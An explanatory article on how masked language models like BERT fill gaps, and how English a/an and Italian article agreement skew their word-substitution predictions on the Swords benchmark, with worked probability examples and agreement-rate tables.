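# How article agreement and other surface cues distort the predictions of masked language models

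## How a masked language model fills a gap, and what an article tells it

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides of them. For "She paid the bill and left the ___", it gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and one would expect *restaurant* near the top and *although* near zero. The best-known masked language model is BERT, which researchers at Google released in 2018. Other researchers soon used its predictions to find words that mean the same as a given word, but articles can interfere with this. The form of an article next to the gap (*a* or *an* in English, *un* or *una* in Italian) depends on the sound or gender of the missing word. The model's predictions reflect this, so a word with the right meaning but the wrong first sound can rank very low.

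### Training on hidden words

The training needs no human labels. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and cut the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 30,000. They picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, and the network had to recover them. A special mask symbol replaced 80 percent of the chosen tokens, and a random token replaced another 10 percent. The last 10 percent stayed unchanged, though the network still had to predict them. They used this mixture because the mask symbol never appears in the text that users later feed to the model, so the network also needs practice on ordinary words.

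Hiding the word lets the network use the text on both sides of it. If the word were visible, the network could simply copy it. Earlier language models mostly worked from left to right, predicting each word from the ones before it. Devlin and colleagues credit the idea of hiding words to the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise from the 1950s.

The best-known chatbots run on left-to-right models, but masked models are still widely used because they process large volumes of text efficiently. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, describe uses including filtering training data and running the search systems that supply documents to chatbots. *NeoMME* (2026) lists ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT as updated masked models, and cites a matched comparison in which masked models did better at classification and retrieval, while left-to-right models did better at generating text.

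The share of hidden tokens has changed since 2018. *moBERTo* (2026), a Portuguese model that continues the training of ModernBERT, hides 30 percent, as ModernBERT did. Park and colleagues mix passages with 5 percent hidden and passages with 50 percent hidden, because they found that light masking helps classification and heavy masking helps retrieval. If each position is chosen independently, the article beside a hidden noun stays visible more than 85 percent of the time under BERT's recipe, about 70 percent of the time at a 30 percent masking rate, and half the time at a 50 percent rate. In every case, the network trains on many hidden nouns whose article is visible.

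### From the gap to a probability

The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In BERT, the starting vector is the sum of one vector for the token itself, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. The vectors then pass through 12 layers in the smaller version of BERT and 24 in the larger. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention recalculates the vector at every position from the vectors at all positions, left and right. At the start, the vector at the gap encodes only that a word is missing and where. By the last layer, it also includes information about the article before the gap, the preposition after it and anything else in the passage that the model learned to use during training.

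A contextual embedding is the vector that a model computes for one occurrence of a word. *Bank* gets a different vector in "she sat on the bank of the river" than in "the bank refused the loan". *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (Wada, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which BERT's vectors for words like *bank* fell into separate groups by usage. A decontextualised embedding is an average of a word's contextual embeddings over many sentences.

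To get from the last vector to probabilities, the model compares it with one stored vector for each entry in the vocabulary. With the notation of Wada and colleagues slightly simplified, the formula is:

P(y | c) = exp(E_y · h + b_y) / Σ_v exp(E_v · h + b_v)

Here c is the context, y is a candidate word, and h is the final vector at the gap. E_y is the output embedding of y, the vector the model stores for that word. The dot product E_y · h multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The bias b_y is a single number that raises or lowers y's score by the same amount in every context. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over every vocabulary entry v makes the probabilities add up to 1.

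Since the probabilities' total is fixed, a word can become less probable when other words' scores rise, even if its own score stays the same. The ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so a word that scores 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. A word that the tokeniser splits into several pieces has no entry of its own, which is one reason why Wada and colleagues call rare words extremely difficult for such models to predict.

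Training adjusts the stored vectors, the biases and all the layers to lower the cross-entropy, which for one hidden token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Averaged over enough text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies of words in such contexts.

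Researchers can test a trained model with the same kind of gap. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took sentences from experiments on human readers, such as "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___", and put the mask symbol at the end. Ettinger compared the model's predictions with each word's cloze probability, the share of people who fill in that word. In 34 two-sentence passages that call for some common sense, the expected word had an average cloze probability of 0.74. The larger BERT ranked it first in 35.3 percent of the passages and among its top five in 52.9 percent. When Ettinger cut the second sentence down to the two words before the gap, the model ranked the expected word first in only 17.6 percent. Its predictions therefore depended partly on words further from the gap.

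### What *a*, *an* and the Italian articles depend on

English *a* and *an* mean the same thing, and the choice between them depends on the sound of the next word, not its spelling. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, compare *a banana* and *an apple* with *a university*, which starts with the *y* sound in *yes*, and *an hour*, where the *h* is silent. Similarly, *a unionized worker* and *an un-ionized particle* take different articles even though *unionized* and *un-ionized* have the same letters. A model trained on text never receives the sound of any word, but the text shows which article writers put before which word, and this is enough information to choose between *a* and *an*.

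*An* is a morphophonetic cue, meaning a word form that depends on a neighbouring sound and so reveals it. The neighbouring word is not always the noun. Adding *sharp* turns *an increase* into *a sharp increase*, and the article then gives no clue to how the noun begins.

Italian articles carry more information. The choice of article depends on the noun's gender, its number, and the first sound of the following word, according to the University of North Carolina's Italian course.

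| | Before most consonants | Before *z* or *s* + consonant | Before a vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a", masculine | un libro | uno zio | un autore |
| "a", feminine | una ragazza | una studentessa | un'amica |
| "the", masculine singular | il libro | lo sport | l'amico |
| "the", masculine plural | i libri | gli studenti | gli amici |
| "the", feminine singular | la ragazza | la studentessa | l'amica |
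| "the", feminine plural | le ragazze | le studentesse | le amiche |

An Italian article agrees with its noun in gender and number, but its form also depends on the sound of the next word. *Lo zio*, "the uncle", becomes *il caro zio*, "the dear uncle", because *caro* now separates the article from the *z*. Both articles are masculine, so an Italian article can indicate a noun's gender even when an adjective comes between them, whereas English *an* indicates only the sound of the next word. A form that reveals a grammatical property of another word is a morphosyntactic cue. Article-noun agreement is the general term for the requirement that an article match the next word in sound or the noun in gender and number.

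The Italian article *l'* leaves a noun's gender open, since it goes with both *amico* and *amica*. Other words besides articles can also show gender. According to the University of Iowa's *Articolo determinativo*, the adjective *bello* ("beautiful") and the demonstrative *quello* ("that") follow the pattern of the definite article when they come before a noun, as in *quel ragazzo* and *quella studentessa*. Determiners, such as articles, demonstratives and possessives, make up 16 percent of all tokens in the Italian collection of Universal Dependencies, a project that labels the grammar of texts in many languages. The five most frequent determiners there are *il*, *la*, *l'*, *i* and *le*.

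### The article as evidence

An article that has to match the missing word is evidence about that word. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

P(word | article, context) ∝ P(word | context) × P(article | word, context)

P(word | context) is the probability of the word given the rest of the sentence but not the form of the article. P(article | word, context) is the probability of that form of the article if the word is the missing one. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, one multiplies the two terms for every word and divides each product by the sum of the products.

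In the invented example "with ___ in the price", an indefinite article and a noun are missing. Suppose that only five nouns are possible, with the probabilities in the first column of figures below, and that *an* has probability 0.99 before a vowel sound and 0.01 before a consonant sound. The 0.01 allows for slips and for words such as *herb*, which takes *an* in American English and *a* in British English.

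| Word | Without the article | Product for *an* | After *an* | After *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rise | 0.40 | 0.0040 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| boost | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| hike | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| upsurge | 0.12 | 0.1188 | 0.58 | 0.002 |
| improvement | 0.08 | 0.0792 | 0.38 | 0.001 |

For *rise* the product is 0.40 × 0.01, and for *upsurge* it is 0.12 × 0.99. The five products add up to 0.206, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities after *an*. *Upsurge* is now about thirty times as probable as *rise*, although *rise* started out more than three times as probable as *upsurge*.

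The article has multiplied the odds of every vowel-initial word against every consonant-initial word by 99, without changing the meaning of the sentence. The odds of *upsurge* against *improvement* are still three to two, and *rise*, *boost* and *hike* keep their proportions. For a softmax to give the same result, the score of *upsurge* must increase by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, relative to the score of *rise*.

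The effect of *a* is much milder. *Rise* goes from 0.40 to 0.50, because the three consonant-initial words already held 80 percent of the probability. These numbers are invented, but English has the same kind of imbalance. Kim and Lee point out that its consonant-initial words vastly outnumber its vowel-initial ones. *An* is therefore rarer than *a* and rules out more words.

Training pushes a masked language model towards the result of this multiplication, though the model does not carry it out as a separate step. Suppose the hidden word after *an* is *upsurge*. A model that ignored the article would give it a probability of 0.12, for a loss of 2.12, while one that used the article would give it 0.58, for a loss of 0.55. Over millions of hidden words, training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. The same applies to gender. After *una*, Italian allows *crescita* ("growth") and excludes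 the masculine *aumento* ("increase"), though either noun can describe what prices are doing.

### Guessing a word and matching a meaning

Given these numbers, the correct probability that the writer used *upsurge* is 0.58, and a model that still ranked *rise* higher would be wrong.

Unlike filling a gap, lexical substitution means listing words that can replace a given word in a sentence, the target word, without changing the core meaning. Wada and colleagues give the example of *great* in "He is a great artist", which a system might replace with *outstanding*, *terrific* or *distinguished*. *Outstanding* would need *an* instead of *a*, but this hardly matters because a writer who chooses it can change the article too.

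The usual benchmark reflects this view of the task. In *Swords*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) define lexical substitution as listing substitutes for a target word in context. They leave out inflection and grammar correction, so substitutes appear in dictionary form, *run* and not *ran*. For each candidate, they asked up to ten people whether they would consider using it if they were writing the sentence. In "her straightforward honesty", 80 percent accepted *sincere* in place of *straightforward* and 20 percent accepted *manifest*. Researchers score systems against the substitutes that people judge good, called gold substitutes. An annotator could in principle reject *hike* for *increase* because "an hike" looks wrong, but Wada and colleagues describe the gold standard as semantic and largely unaffected by such clashes.

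In terms of Bayes' rule, the problem comes from the factor P(article | word, context). This factor helps identify the word the author wrote, but in lexical substitution that word is already known. The author chose *an* to suit *increase*, and *an* has no bearing on whether *hike* means the same. A system that ranks substitutes by their probability in the gap still multiplies by this factor, so it marks down *hike* and *boost* for a reason unrelated to their meaning.

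Removing the article's influence, for instance by averaging the predictions over both articles, would not limit the predictions to synonyms. *Fall* and *drop* fit "with a ___ in the price" as well as *rise* does, though the invented list leaves them out to keep the example simple. P(word | context) measures how well a word fits a gap, and opposites often fit the same gaps. Some systems therefore leave the target word in place and read the model's predictions at that position. This is possible because BERT's training included predicting some tokens that were left unchanged. The vector then carries the target's meaning, but the article is still next to the target and can still affect the predictions.

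Favoring nouns that fit the existing article is useful in one setting, a writing tool that can change only a single word. Inserting *hike* after "an" would produce "an hike", so *upsurge* is the safer suggestion. In English, correcting the article means deleting one letter. In Italian, a noun of the other gender can require a new article, adjective ending and participle, so the case for keeping the same gender is slightly stronger, though it rests on convenience rather than meaning.

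Researchers also use lists of predicted words to describe what a word means, and in that case no writer is there to correct the article. *DHPLT* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova, 2026) is a collection of web text in 41 languages for studying how meanings shift over time. It represents each of 100 sampled uses of a word by the 15 substitutes that a masked language model ranks highest. If *a* comes before the word in some of those uses and an adjective or *the* in others, the lists can differ even when the meaning is the same.

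## English word substitution after a and an

Wada and colleagues tested how strongly the article affects BERT's suggestions for nouns directly after *a* or *an*. They calculated the agreement rate, which is the percentage of suggested substitutes that fit the article already in the sentence, and compared it with the rate for the gold substitutes in the Swords benchmark. The result therefore depends on what the human judges behind Swords were asked to do.

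### How annotators judged the gold substitutes

Earlier benchmarks asked people to think of substitutes themselves. Lee and colleagues found that this leaves out many good but uncommon words, so for Swords they gave people candidates to judge. They took short passages from an older benchmark, CoInCo, and picked one target word in each. The candidates came from CoInCo's annotators and from Roget's Thesaurus. Swords has 1,132 targets, 418 of them nouns, with about 61 candidates per target.

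Three people first judged each candidate, and if at least one approved it, seven more judged it. A candidate's score is the percentage of its judges who approved it. Lee and colleagues call a candidate acceptable if its score is above 50 percent, and conceivable if its score is above zero. The average target has 4.1 acceptable substitutes and 21.4 conceivable ones.

Stopping after three rejections could discard good words, so Lee and colleagues collected all ten judgements on the candidates for 89 targets. About a third of the candidates that the first three judges rejected would have received at least one later vote, but fewer than 1 percent of those would have become acceptable. The lists of conceivable words are therefore less complete than the lists of acceptable words.

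The instructions told annotators to set a high bar while "ignoring grammar". In one example, *ate* can replace *munched* in "They munched on the snacks", although "ate on the snacks" is ungrammatical. None of the examples involves *a* or *an*, but an annotator who followed the instructions would approve *hike* after *an*.

### Reading substitutes off BERT's probabilities

Lee and colleagues tested two simple ways of getting substitutes from BERT. BERT-K keeps the target word in the sentence, and BERT-M replaces it with the mask symbol. Both take the 50 most probable words at that position. Lee and colleagues expected BERT-M to do badly because its input lacks the target word, and included it mainly to measure how much that word matters.

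Both systems can then rerank their candidates with a second score. To compute it, they put each candidate into the sentence and compare its contextual embedding with that of the original word. The results below include reranking unless stated otherwise.

The two systems tend to make different mistakes. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, observed that masking the target often gives words that suit the sentence but differ in meaning from the target. Leaving it visible gives mostly synonyms and inflected forms of the target itself. Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models*, found that models recovered more of the gold substitutes on an older benchmark, SemEval 2007, when the target was visible.

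They also tried giving the target more weight, with the formula

P(s | C, T) ∝ P(s | C) × P(s | T) / P(s)^β

Here s is a possible substitute, C is the context and T is the target. P(s | T) is higher for words whose embeddings resemble the target's, and dividing by P(s)^β penalises frequent words. With this change, the share of gold substitutes in BERT's top ten rose from 38.8 to 42.6 percent. But P(s | C) is still one of the factors, and it depends on the article.

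### How Swords scores a system

Swords scores a system's ten highest-ranked words, after converting them to dictionary form:

precision = acceptable words in the top ten / words in the top ten

recall = acceptable words in the top ten / the smaller of 10 and the number of acceptable words

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. The limit of 10 in the recall formula avoids penalizing a system when there are 17 good words but only ten places.

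One of the sentences is "The e-commerce free zone is situated in north Dubai", with *zone* as the target. *Zone* has seven acceptable substitutes, including *district* and *area*. BERT-K's top ten contains four of them, along with misses such as *park* and *ville*. Precision is 4/10, recall is 4/7, and F is 0.47. The same formulas work for the 17 conceivable words. BERT-K has six of these, because *city* and *belt* now count as well, and precision, recall and F are all 6/10.

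These figures use the strict setting, which counts any word outside the gold list as an error. The lenient setting first removes candidates that the annotators never judged, such as *park*, so lower-ranked candidates move up. This is fairer to a system that proposes a good word missing from the thesaurus.

Wada and colleagues report F scores on a scale of 0 to 100. In the strict setting, BERT-K scores 19.2 against acceptable words and 30.4 against conceivable words, while BERT-M scores 16.2 and 25.4. In the lenient setting, BERT-K scores 32.4 against acceptable words, while a second group of human judges scores 48.8. People often disagree about substitutes, so even a very good system would score well below 100.

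An F score does not show why a system missed a word. BERT-K might leave out *hike* because of the article, because *hike* is less common, or because the model represents its meaning poorly. The agreement rate measures the article's effect more directly.

### Agreement rates after *a* and *an*

Wada and colleagues used CMUdict, a dictionary of English pronunciations, to look up the first sound of each system's top ten candidates and of the gold substitutes.

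| | Fits *a* | Fits *an* |
|---|---|---|
| Gold substitutes | 86.8% | 26.9% |
| BERT-K, before reranking | 91.1% | 54.0% |
| BERT-K | 94.2% | 56.0% |
| BERT-M | 99.5% | 88.0% |

The gold rate is how often a suitable substitute fits the article when judges ignore the article. Most suitable substitutes fit after *a*, because most English words start with a consonant sound, but only about a quarter fit after *an*. A system that chose words only by meaning should come close to both rates.

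Comparing the systems with 50 percent instead of the gold rate would be misleading. BERT-K's 56.0 percent after *an* would look almost unbiased, although it is more than twice the gold rate. Its 94.2 percent after *a* would look heavily biased, although the gold rate is already 86.8 percent. Zero would also be the wrong baseline, since some of the best substitutes do fit the article, such as *agreement* for *accord*. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) handles the same imbalance in a different task by weighting results for *a* and *an* by how common each article is.

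In percentage points, the effect of *an* looks much larger than the effect of *a*, partly because 86.8 percent of the gold substitutes after *a* already start with a consonant, which leaves little room for an increase. Odds give a better comparison. After *an*, the gold lists have about 0.37 vowel-initial words for every consonant-initial one, and BERT-M's lists have 7.3, which is 20 times as many. After *a*, the gold lists have 6.6 consonant-initial words for every vowel-initial one, and BERT-M's lists have nearly 200, or about 30 times as many. For BERT-K, the odds shift by a factor of 3.5 after *an* and 2.5 after *a*. Both articles skew the lists by roughly similar factors, but *an* hurts the predictions more because most of the good substitutes after it start with a consonant.

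Giving the model the target word reduces the bias, presumably because the word is direct evidence of the meaning and the model relies less on the surrounding words. Reranking slightly increases the bias, but BERT-K's agreement rate after *an* is twice the gold rate even before reranking, so most of the bias is already present in BERT's probabilities.

### *An increase* and *an accord*

Wada and colleagues include a table of BERT-K's top five candidates for two sentences containing *an*. One describes a loan extension "with an increase in the conversion price", and the other begins "Under an accord signed yesterday". The table also sorts the conceivable gold words by their first sound.

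| | *increase* | *accord* |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, starting with a consonant sound | boost, gain, raise, hike, rise, swell, surge, growth, cumulation, swelling, step-up | pact, contract, deal, treaty |
| Gold, starting with a vowel sound | upsurge, enlargement, addition, escalation, expansion, upgrade, exaggeration | arrangement, agreement |
| BERT-K's top five | increased, rise, enhancement, increasing, addition | understanding, agreement, pact, arrangement, agreeing |

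For *increase*, BERT-K finds *rise* and *addition* but misses *boost*, *gain*, *raise* and *hike*, the four words the annotators rated highest. For *accord*, it finds *agreement*, *pact* and *arrangement* but misses *contract*, *deal* and *treaty*. Every gold word it misses for *accord* starts with a consonant sound. In total, 8 of BERT-K's 10 suggestions start with a vowel sound, compared with 9 of the 24 gold words.

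The article does not explain all of these results. *Rise* and *pact* both clash with *an* but rank second and third in their lists, so strong evidence from the target word can outweigh the article. BERT-K also misses *upsurge*, *expansion* and *escalation*, which all fit *an*. Some of these words are uncommon, and BERT tends to rank uncommon words low anyway.

Another problem is that inflected forms of the target raise BERT-K's agreement rate even if the article has no influence on them, because they nearly always fit the same article as the target. For example, *increased* and *increasing* start with a vowel sound because *increase* does, and BERT-K probably suggests them because its input sentence contains *increase*.

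BERT-M helps separate the two explanations because it chooses its 50 candidates without seeing the target, so it cannot copy from it. If copying were the main cause, BERT-M should have a lower agreement rate than BERT-K, but its rate is much higher. The article seems to be responsible, because the remaining context could favor some vowel-initial words by chance but is unlikely to favor them after *an* and consonant-initial words after *a*.

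A more direct test would change only the article, from *an increase* to *the increase*, and compare the two lists. Wada and colleagues instead compared each list with the gold substitutes, so their figures do not completely isolate the article's effect.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The figures for *an* come from only five sentences, as Wada and colleagues note in a footnote. With ten candidates per sentence, BERT-M's 88.0 percent is 44 out of 50, and BERT-K's 56.0 percent is 28 out of 50. If all 50 candidates were independent, BERT-K's margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, which would still leave it well clear of the gold rate.

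But the candidates are not independent. All ten candidates for *accord* come from the same sentence and target, so an unusual target can affect all of them. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, and five nouns are too few to estimate a typical rate for English.

One can still check whether a single odd sentence could be behind the result. BERT-M has only six candidates that clash with *an*, so whichever sentence one removes, at least 34 of the remaining 40 (85 percent) fit. For BERT-K, the rate could end up anywhere from 45 to 70 percent, and the gold rate would change too, so its result is less secure. It helps that the systems and the annotators worked on the same five targets, because an unusual choice of nouns affects both sides of the comparison.

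The evidence for *a* is stronger, although the gap in percentage points is smaller. Wada and colleagues' reported rates for systems after *a* all match whole numbers of candidates out of 190, which suggests 19 sentences. If so, BERT-M proposed only one vowel-initial word among 190 candidates, compared with about 25 at the gold rate. One or two strange sentences could not produce that difference. BERT-K proposed 11, which is also below the gold rate but is weaker evidence.

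The evidence is good enough to conclude that the article strongly affects BERT-M and probably affects BERT-K. The exact size of the effect after *an* is much less certain.

Article agreement also cannot explain much of BERT's overall shortfall on Swords. Even if all 24 of these sentences are in the test portion, they make up only about 3 percent of its 762 targets. Adjectives after an article, as in "a great artist", would add some more cases. Still, fixing the problem completely would barely change the average F score, though it could make a large difference to someone looking for another word for *increase*.

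### Should a substitute fit the article?

The Swords rule of ignoring grammar is open to objection. Vladika and colleagues argue that a substitute should suit the context and ideally preserve the sentence's grammatical structure. By that standard, *hike* is a poor substitute after *an*.

Vladika et al. support their view with a survey of 21 colleagues, who chose between substitutes for words in 60 CoInCo sentences. The options were the gold words and suggestions from two systems based on masked language models. One system, the researchers' own, shows the model the original sentence followed by a masked copy. Respondents preferred that system's suggestions in 43.8 percent of answers and the gold words in 33.0 percent.

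The survey gives little support to the objection about articles, however. Some questions showed respondents a blank instead of the target and had them pick one word, so they could judge only how well it fit the context. On these questions, they chose the gold word 41 percent of the time and the word from the researchers' system 38 percent of the time. In one published example, the target is *exercised* in a sentence about stock options, and respondents strongly preferred *execute* to *use*. Neither word has the right ending for the sentence, so they must have been judging meaning rather than grammar.

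The objection is stronger when nobody will go back and change the article. In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) use large language models to propose and check substitutes, then train left-to-right models to give more probability to synonyms of the next word. They prompt for substitutes in the same grammatical form as the target, and one prompt includes the instruction that the word "must drop in directly". The prompts do not mention *a* or *an*, but a strict reading would rule out *hike* after *an*. That would be sensible, because a left-to-right model has already produced the article when it chooses the noun, and rewarding *hike* after *an* would teach it to write "an hike".

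In other systems, the fixed article is a design choice. *ParaLS* (Qiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generates substitutes with a paraphraser, a model that rewords whole sentences and so could replace "an increase" with "a hike". But to get many alternatives for one word, *ParaLS* forces the paraphraser to repeat everything before that word, including the article. The paraphraser then has to generate a noun to follow *an*, much as BERT does.

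A person revising a sentence can change the article to suit a new word, and a writing tool could do the same. The tool could rank words by meaning first and then check their pronunciation. It could then correct the article, or hide the words that clash with it if the user wants a direct replacement. The ranking has to come first because if the article has already excluded *hike* from the list of candidates, correcting the article later will not restore the word.

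## Finding substitutes by similarity instead of prediction

If a system ranks words by how closely their meaning matches the target's, instead of by their probability in the gap, a low probability after *an* no longer counts against *hike*. Wada and colleagues built such a system in 2022, which looks for words whose decontextualised embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the target's vector. The article can still influence the ranking, because the target's vector comes from a sentence that contains *an*.

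### Building the vectors

The system chooses from the 30,000 most common words in OSCAR, a large collection of web text. Unlike BERT's vocabulary, this list has no word pieces. If the tokeniser splits a word, the system averages the vectors of the pieces, which lets it propose rare words that BERT-K cannot.

For each word on the list, Wada and colleagues draw 300 sentences that contain it and run them through the model. They add up the word's contextual embeddings from all layers except the first two and the last two, which means layers 3 to 22 in the larger BERT. The decontextualised embedding is the average of these sums:

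f(y) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_ℓ f^ℓ(y, c_i)

Here y is the candidate word, c_i is the i-th sampled sentence, N is 300, and f^ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ.

Averaging should reduce the article's influence, because only some of the 300 sentences for *hike* will have *a* before it, while others will have *the*, *price* or *proposed*. But *hike* almost never follows *an*, and *upsurge* almost never follows *a*, so each average probably keeps a trace of the word's usual article.

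A single average works badly for a word like *bank*, because it mixes the river sense with the financial one. The system therefore sorts each word's 300 vectors into four clusters with K-means. This algorithm assigns every vector to the nearest of four centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. Each cluster k has its own average, f^k(y). Every word gets four clusters however many meanings it has, and a cluster can form around something other than a meaning, such as an article.

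### Scoring the candidates

The system compares vectors by their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The score of candidate y for target x in sentence c is

S(y | x, c) = max_k [ λ cos(f^k(y), f(x, c)) + (1 − λ) cos(f^k(y), f^j(x)) ]

The first cosine compares the candidate with the target as it appears in this sentence. The second compares the candidate with f^j(x), the average of the target's cluster that is closest to this use. Wada and colleagues set λ to 0.7 after tuning it on the Swords development set.

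Suppose, with invented numbers, that *upsurge* has an in-context cosine of 0.66 with *increase* and an out-of-context cosine of 0.64, while *hike* has 0.60 and 0.80. *Upsurge* would rank higher on the in-context cosine alone. With λ at 0.7, *hike* ranks higher, scoring 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.660 against 0.654 for *upsurge*. The sentence affects the out-of-context cosine only through the choice of cluster, so an article has less influence on it.

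The second cosine helps BART, which has an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it, much more than it helps BERT. Before reranking, using only the in-context cosine lowers the strict F score on conceivable words from 34.0 to 26.2 with BART and from 34.4 to 34.1 with BERT. Wada and colleagues conclude that BART's contextual embeddings contain a lot of information about the sentence that has little to do with the target's meaning.

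The clusters matter too. With one cluster per word, BERT's score is 32.9, and with a randomly chosen cluster it is 30.6.

Next, a spelling filter removes words that look too much like the target. It counts the single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one word into the other, divides by the length of the longer word, and removes any candidate that scores below 0.5. *Payer* differs from *pay* by two letters out of five, or 0.4, so the filter removes it.

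Finally, the system reranks the best 50 candidates. Like BERT-K, it compares each candidate's contextual embedding in the sentence with the target's, but it averages over several layers instead of using only the last:

S(y | x, c) = (1/|Z|) Σ_ℓ cos(f^ℓ(y, c), f^ℓ(x, c))

Z is the set of layers in use, and |Z| is how many there are. This score takes the sentence into account for both words, but it requires a separate run of the model for each candidate, which would take a lot of computation for all 30,000.

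### Accuracy on Swords

The table gives F scores in the strict setting.

| | Acceptable words | Conceivable words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-K | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| GPT-3, shown worked examples | 22.7 | 36.3 |
| Similarity, BERT | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| Similarity, BERT, no reranking | 20.7 | 34.4 |
| Similarity, BERT, no reranking or filter | 20.2 | 32.4 |
| Similarity, XLNet | 23.3 | 37.4 |
| Similarity, DeBERTa-V3 | 24.5 | 39.9 |

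The similarity method beats BERT-K when both use the same underlying model, and switching to DeBERTa-V3 adds another five points on conceivable words. The older approach could not use DeBERTa-V3, which is not trained to generate words.

Rare words explain more of this improvement than article agreement does, since article agreement affects few Swords targets. Wada and colleagues counted the correct substitutes that occur fewer than 50,000 times in a large web corpus. BERT-K found 121, while the similarity method found 241 with BERT and 429 with DeBERTa-V3. But rare words don't explain all of it. When Wada and colleagues cut the list to 10,000 words, the similarity method found only 72 of the rare substitutes but still scored 32.6 on conceivable words, two points above BERT-K.

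### How much the spelling filter contributes

The next table gives agreement rates, with the figures for *an* again based on only five sentences.

| | Fits *a* | Fits *an* |
|---|---|---|
| Gold substitutes | 86.8% | 26.9% |
| BERT-K | 94.2% | 56.0% |
| BERT-K, no reranking | 91.1% | 54.0% |
| Similarity, BERT | 88.4% | 24.0% |
| Similarity, BERT, no reranking | 86.8% | 18.0% |
| Similarity, BERT, no reranking or filter | 86.8% | 44.0% |

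The rate after *an* falls from 56.0 to 24.0 percent, close to the gold rate, when similarity replaces prediction, but the spelling filter may account for some of this drop. Turning the filter off raises the rate from 18.0 to 44.0 percent, or from 9 candidates in 50 to 22.

The likely reason is that the filter removes inflected forms such as *increased*, which usually fit the same article as the target, as they do in BERT-K's lists. The next words on the list then move into the top ten, and most English words start with a consonant sound. This is an inference, because Wada and colleagues do not list the removed words, but it is consistent with the counts. The 13 extra vowel-initial words amount to two or three per sentence, about as many as the inflected forms of a typical target.

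This complicates the comparison with BERT-K, which has no spelling filter. When neither method uses a filter or reranking, the rates are 54.0 percent for BERT-K and 44.0 percent for the similarity method, a difference of five words in 50. Most of the apparent improvement after *an* may therefore come from the filter.

The filter also explains how the rate can fall to 18.0 percent, well below the gold rate. When the target starts with a vowel, most of the words the filter removes do too, and some of them might be good substitutes. In a Swords sentence about "growing interest", the annotators' top-rated substitute for *interest* is *interestedness*. It differs by 6 letters out of 14, so the filter would remove it.

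The results after *a* are better evidence for the similarity method. Before reranking, BERT-K proposes 17 vowel-initial words out of 190. The similarity method proposes 25, with or without the filter, which matches the number expected from the gold rate.

### Models and layers that keep the cue

Wada and colleagues also ran the full method, with filter and reranking, on other models.

| Model | Fits *a* | Fits *an* |
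|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4% | 24.0% |
| DeBERTa-V3 | 86.8% | 32.0% |
| ELECTRA | 88.4% | 36.0% |
| XLNet | 83.2% | 38.0% |
| SpanBERT | 97.9% | 46.0% |
| BART decoder | 91.1% | 46.0% |
| MPNet | 91.6% | 52.0% |
| BART encoder | 89.5% | 62.0% |

With the BART encoder, the rate after *an* is higher than BERT-K's, even though the filter has removed most inflected forms of the target. The article must be affecting the vectors themselves. For *increase*, BART's top five are *rise*, *uptick*, *hike*, *improvement* and *upping*, while DeBERTa-V3's are *boost*, *rise*, *raise*, *hike* and *reduction*. The first four of DeBERTa-V3's suggestions are gold words, and all four clash with *an*. The fifth, *reduction*, means the opposite of *increase*, so similar vectors do not guarantee similar meanings.

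Wada and colleagues suggest that the differences may come from training. BART's decoder learns to predict the next word from the current position, and SpanBERT learns to predict hidden words from the vectors of nearby ones, so both need vectors that contain information about neighbouring words. This explanation fits SpanBERT's very high rate after *a* but is less convincing for BART, whose encoder has a higher rate after *an* than its decoder. With only five sentences, the order of the models in the middle of the table could easily change.

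Scores also depend on the layer used. With a single layer, BERT scores 24.4 on conceivable words using the first layer, 34.6 using layer 16 and 27.8 using the last. SpanBERT drops from 33.1 with a middle layer to 8.8 with the last. BERT-K generates its candidates from the last layer, which is one of the less suitable layers for this task.

The first layer mostly reflects spelling. For *care* in "I do not care about law", eight of the ten nearest words in BERT's first layer contain the letters *care* but are long enough to pass the spelling filter, including *skincare* and *healthcare*. Wada and colleagues attribute this to first-layer vectors still being close to the input embeddings, so that words sharing a word piece are near each other.

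Vectors in the last layer reflect the neighbouring words more. For "growing interest in use of 900 service", the last layer of BART's decoder gives *participation*, *uptick*, *decline*, *faith* and *surge*. These words have little in common except that *in* often follows them, and *in* is the word the decoder has to predict at that point.

BERT's last layer gives a different kind of list for the same sentence: *appetite*, *attracting*, *attractiveness*, *actively*, *demand*, *attention*, *intrigued*, *popularity*, *enthusiasm* and *flocking*. Seven of the ten start with a vowel sound, although the word before *interest* is *growing* and there is no *an*. Only three of the ten words from layer 12 do. Wada and colleagues take this as a sign that the last-layer vectors contain information about how the word sounds.

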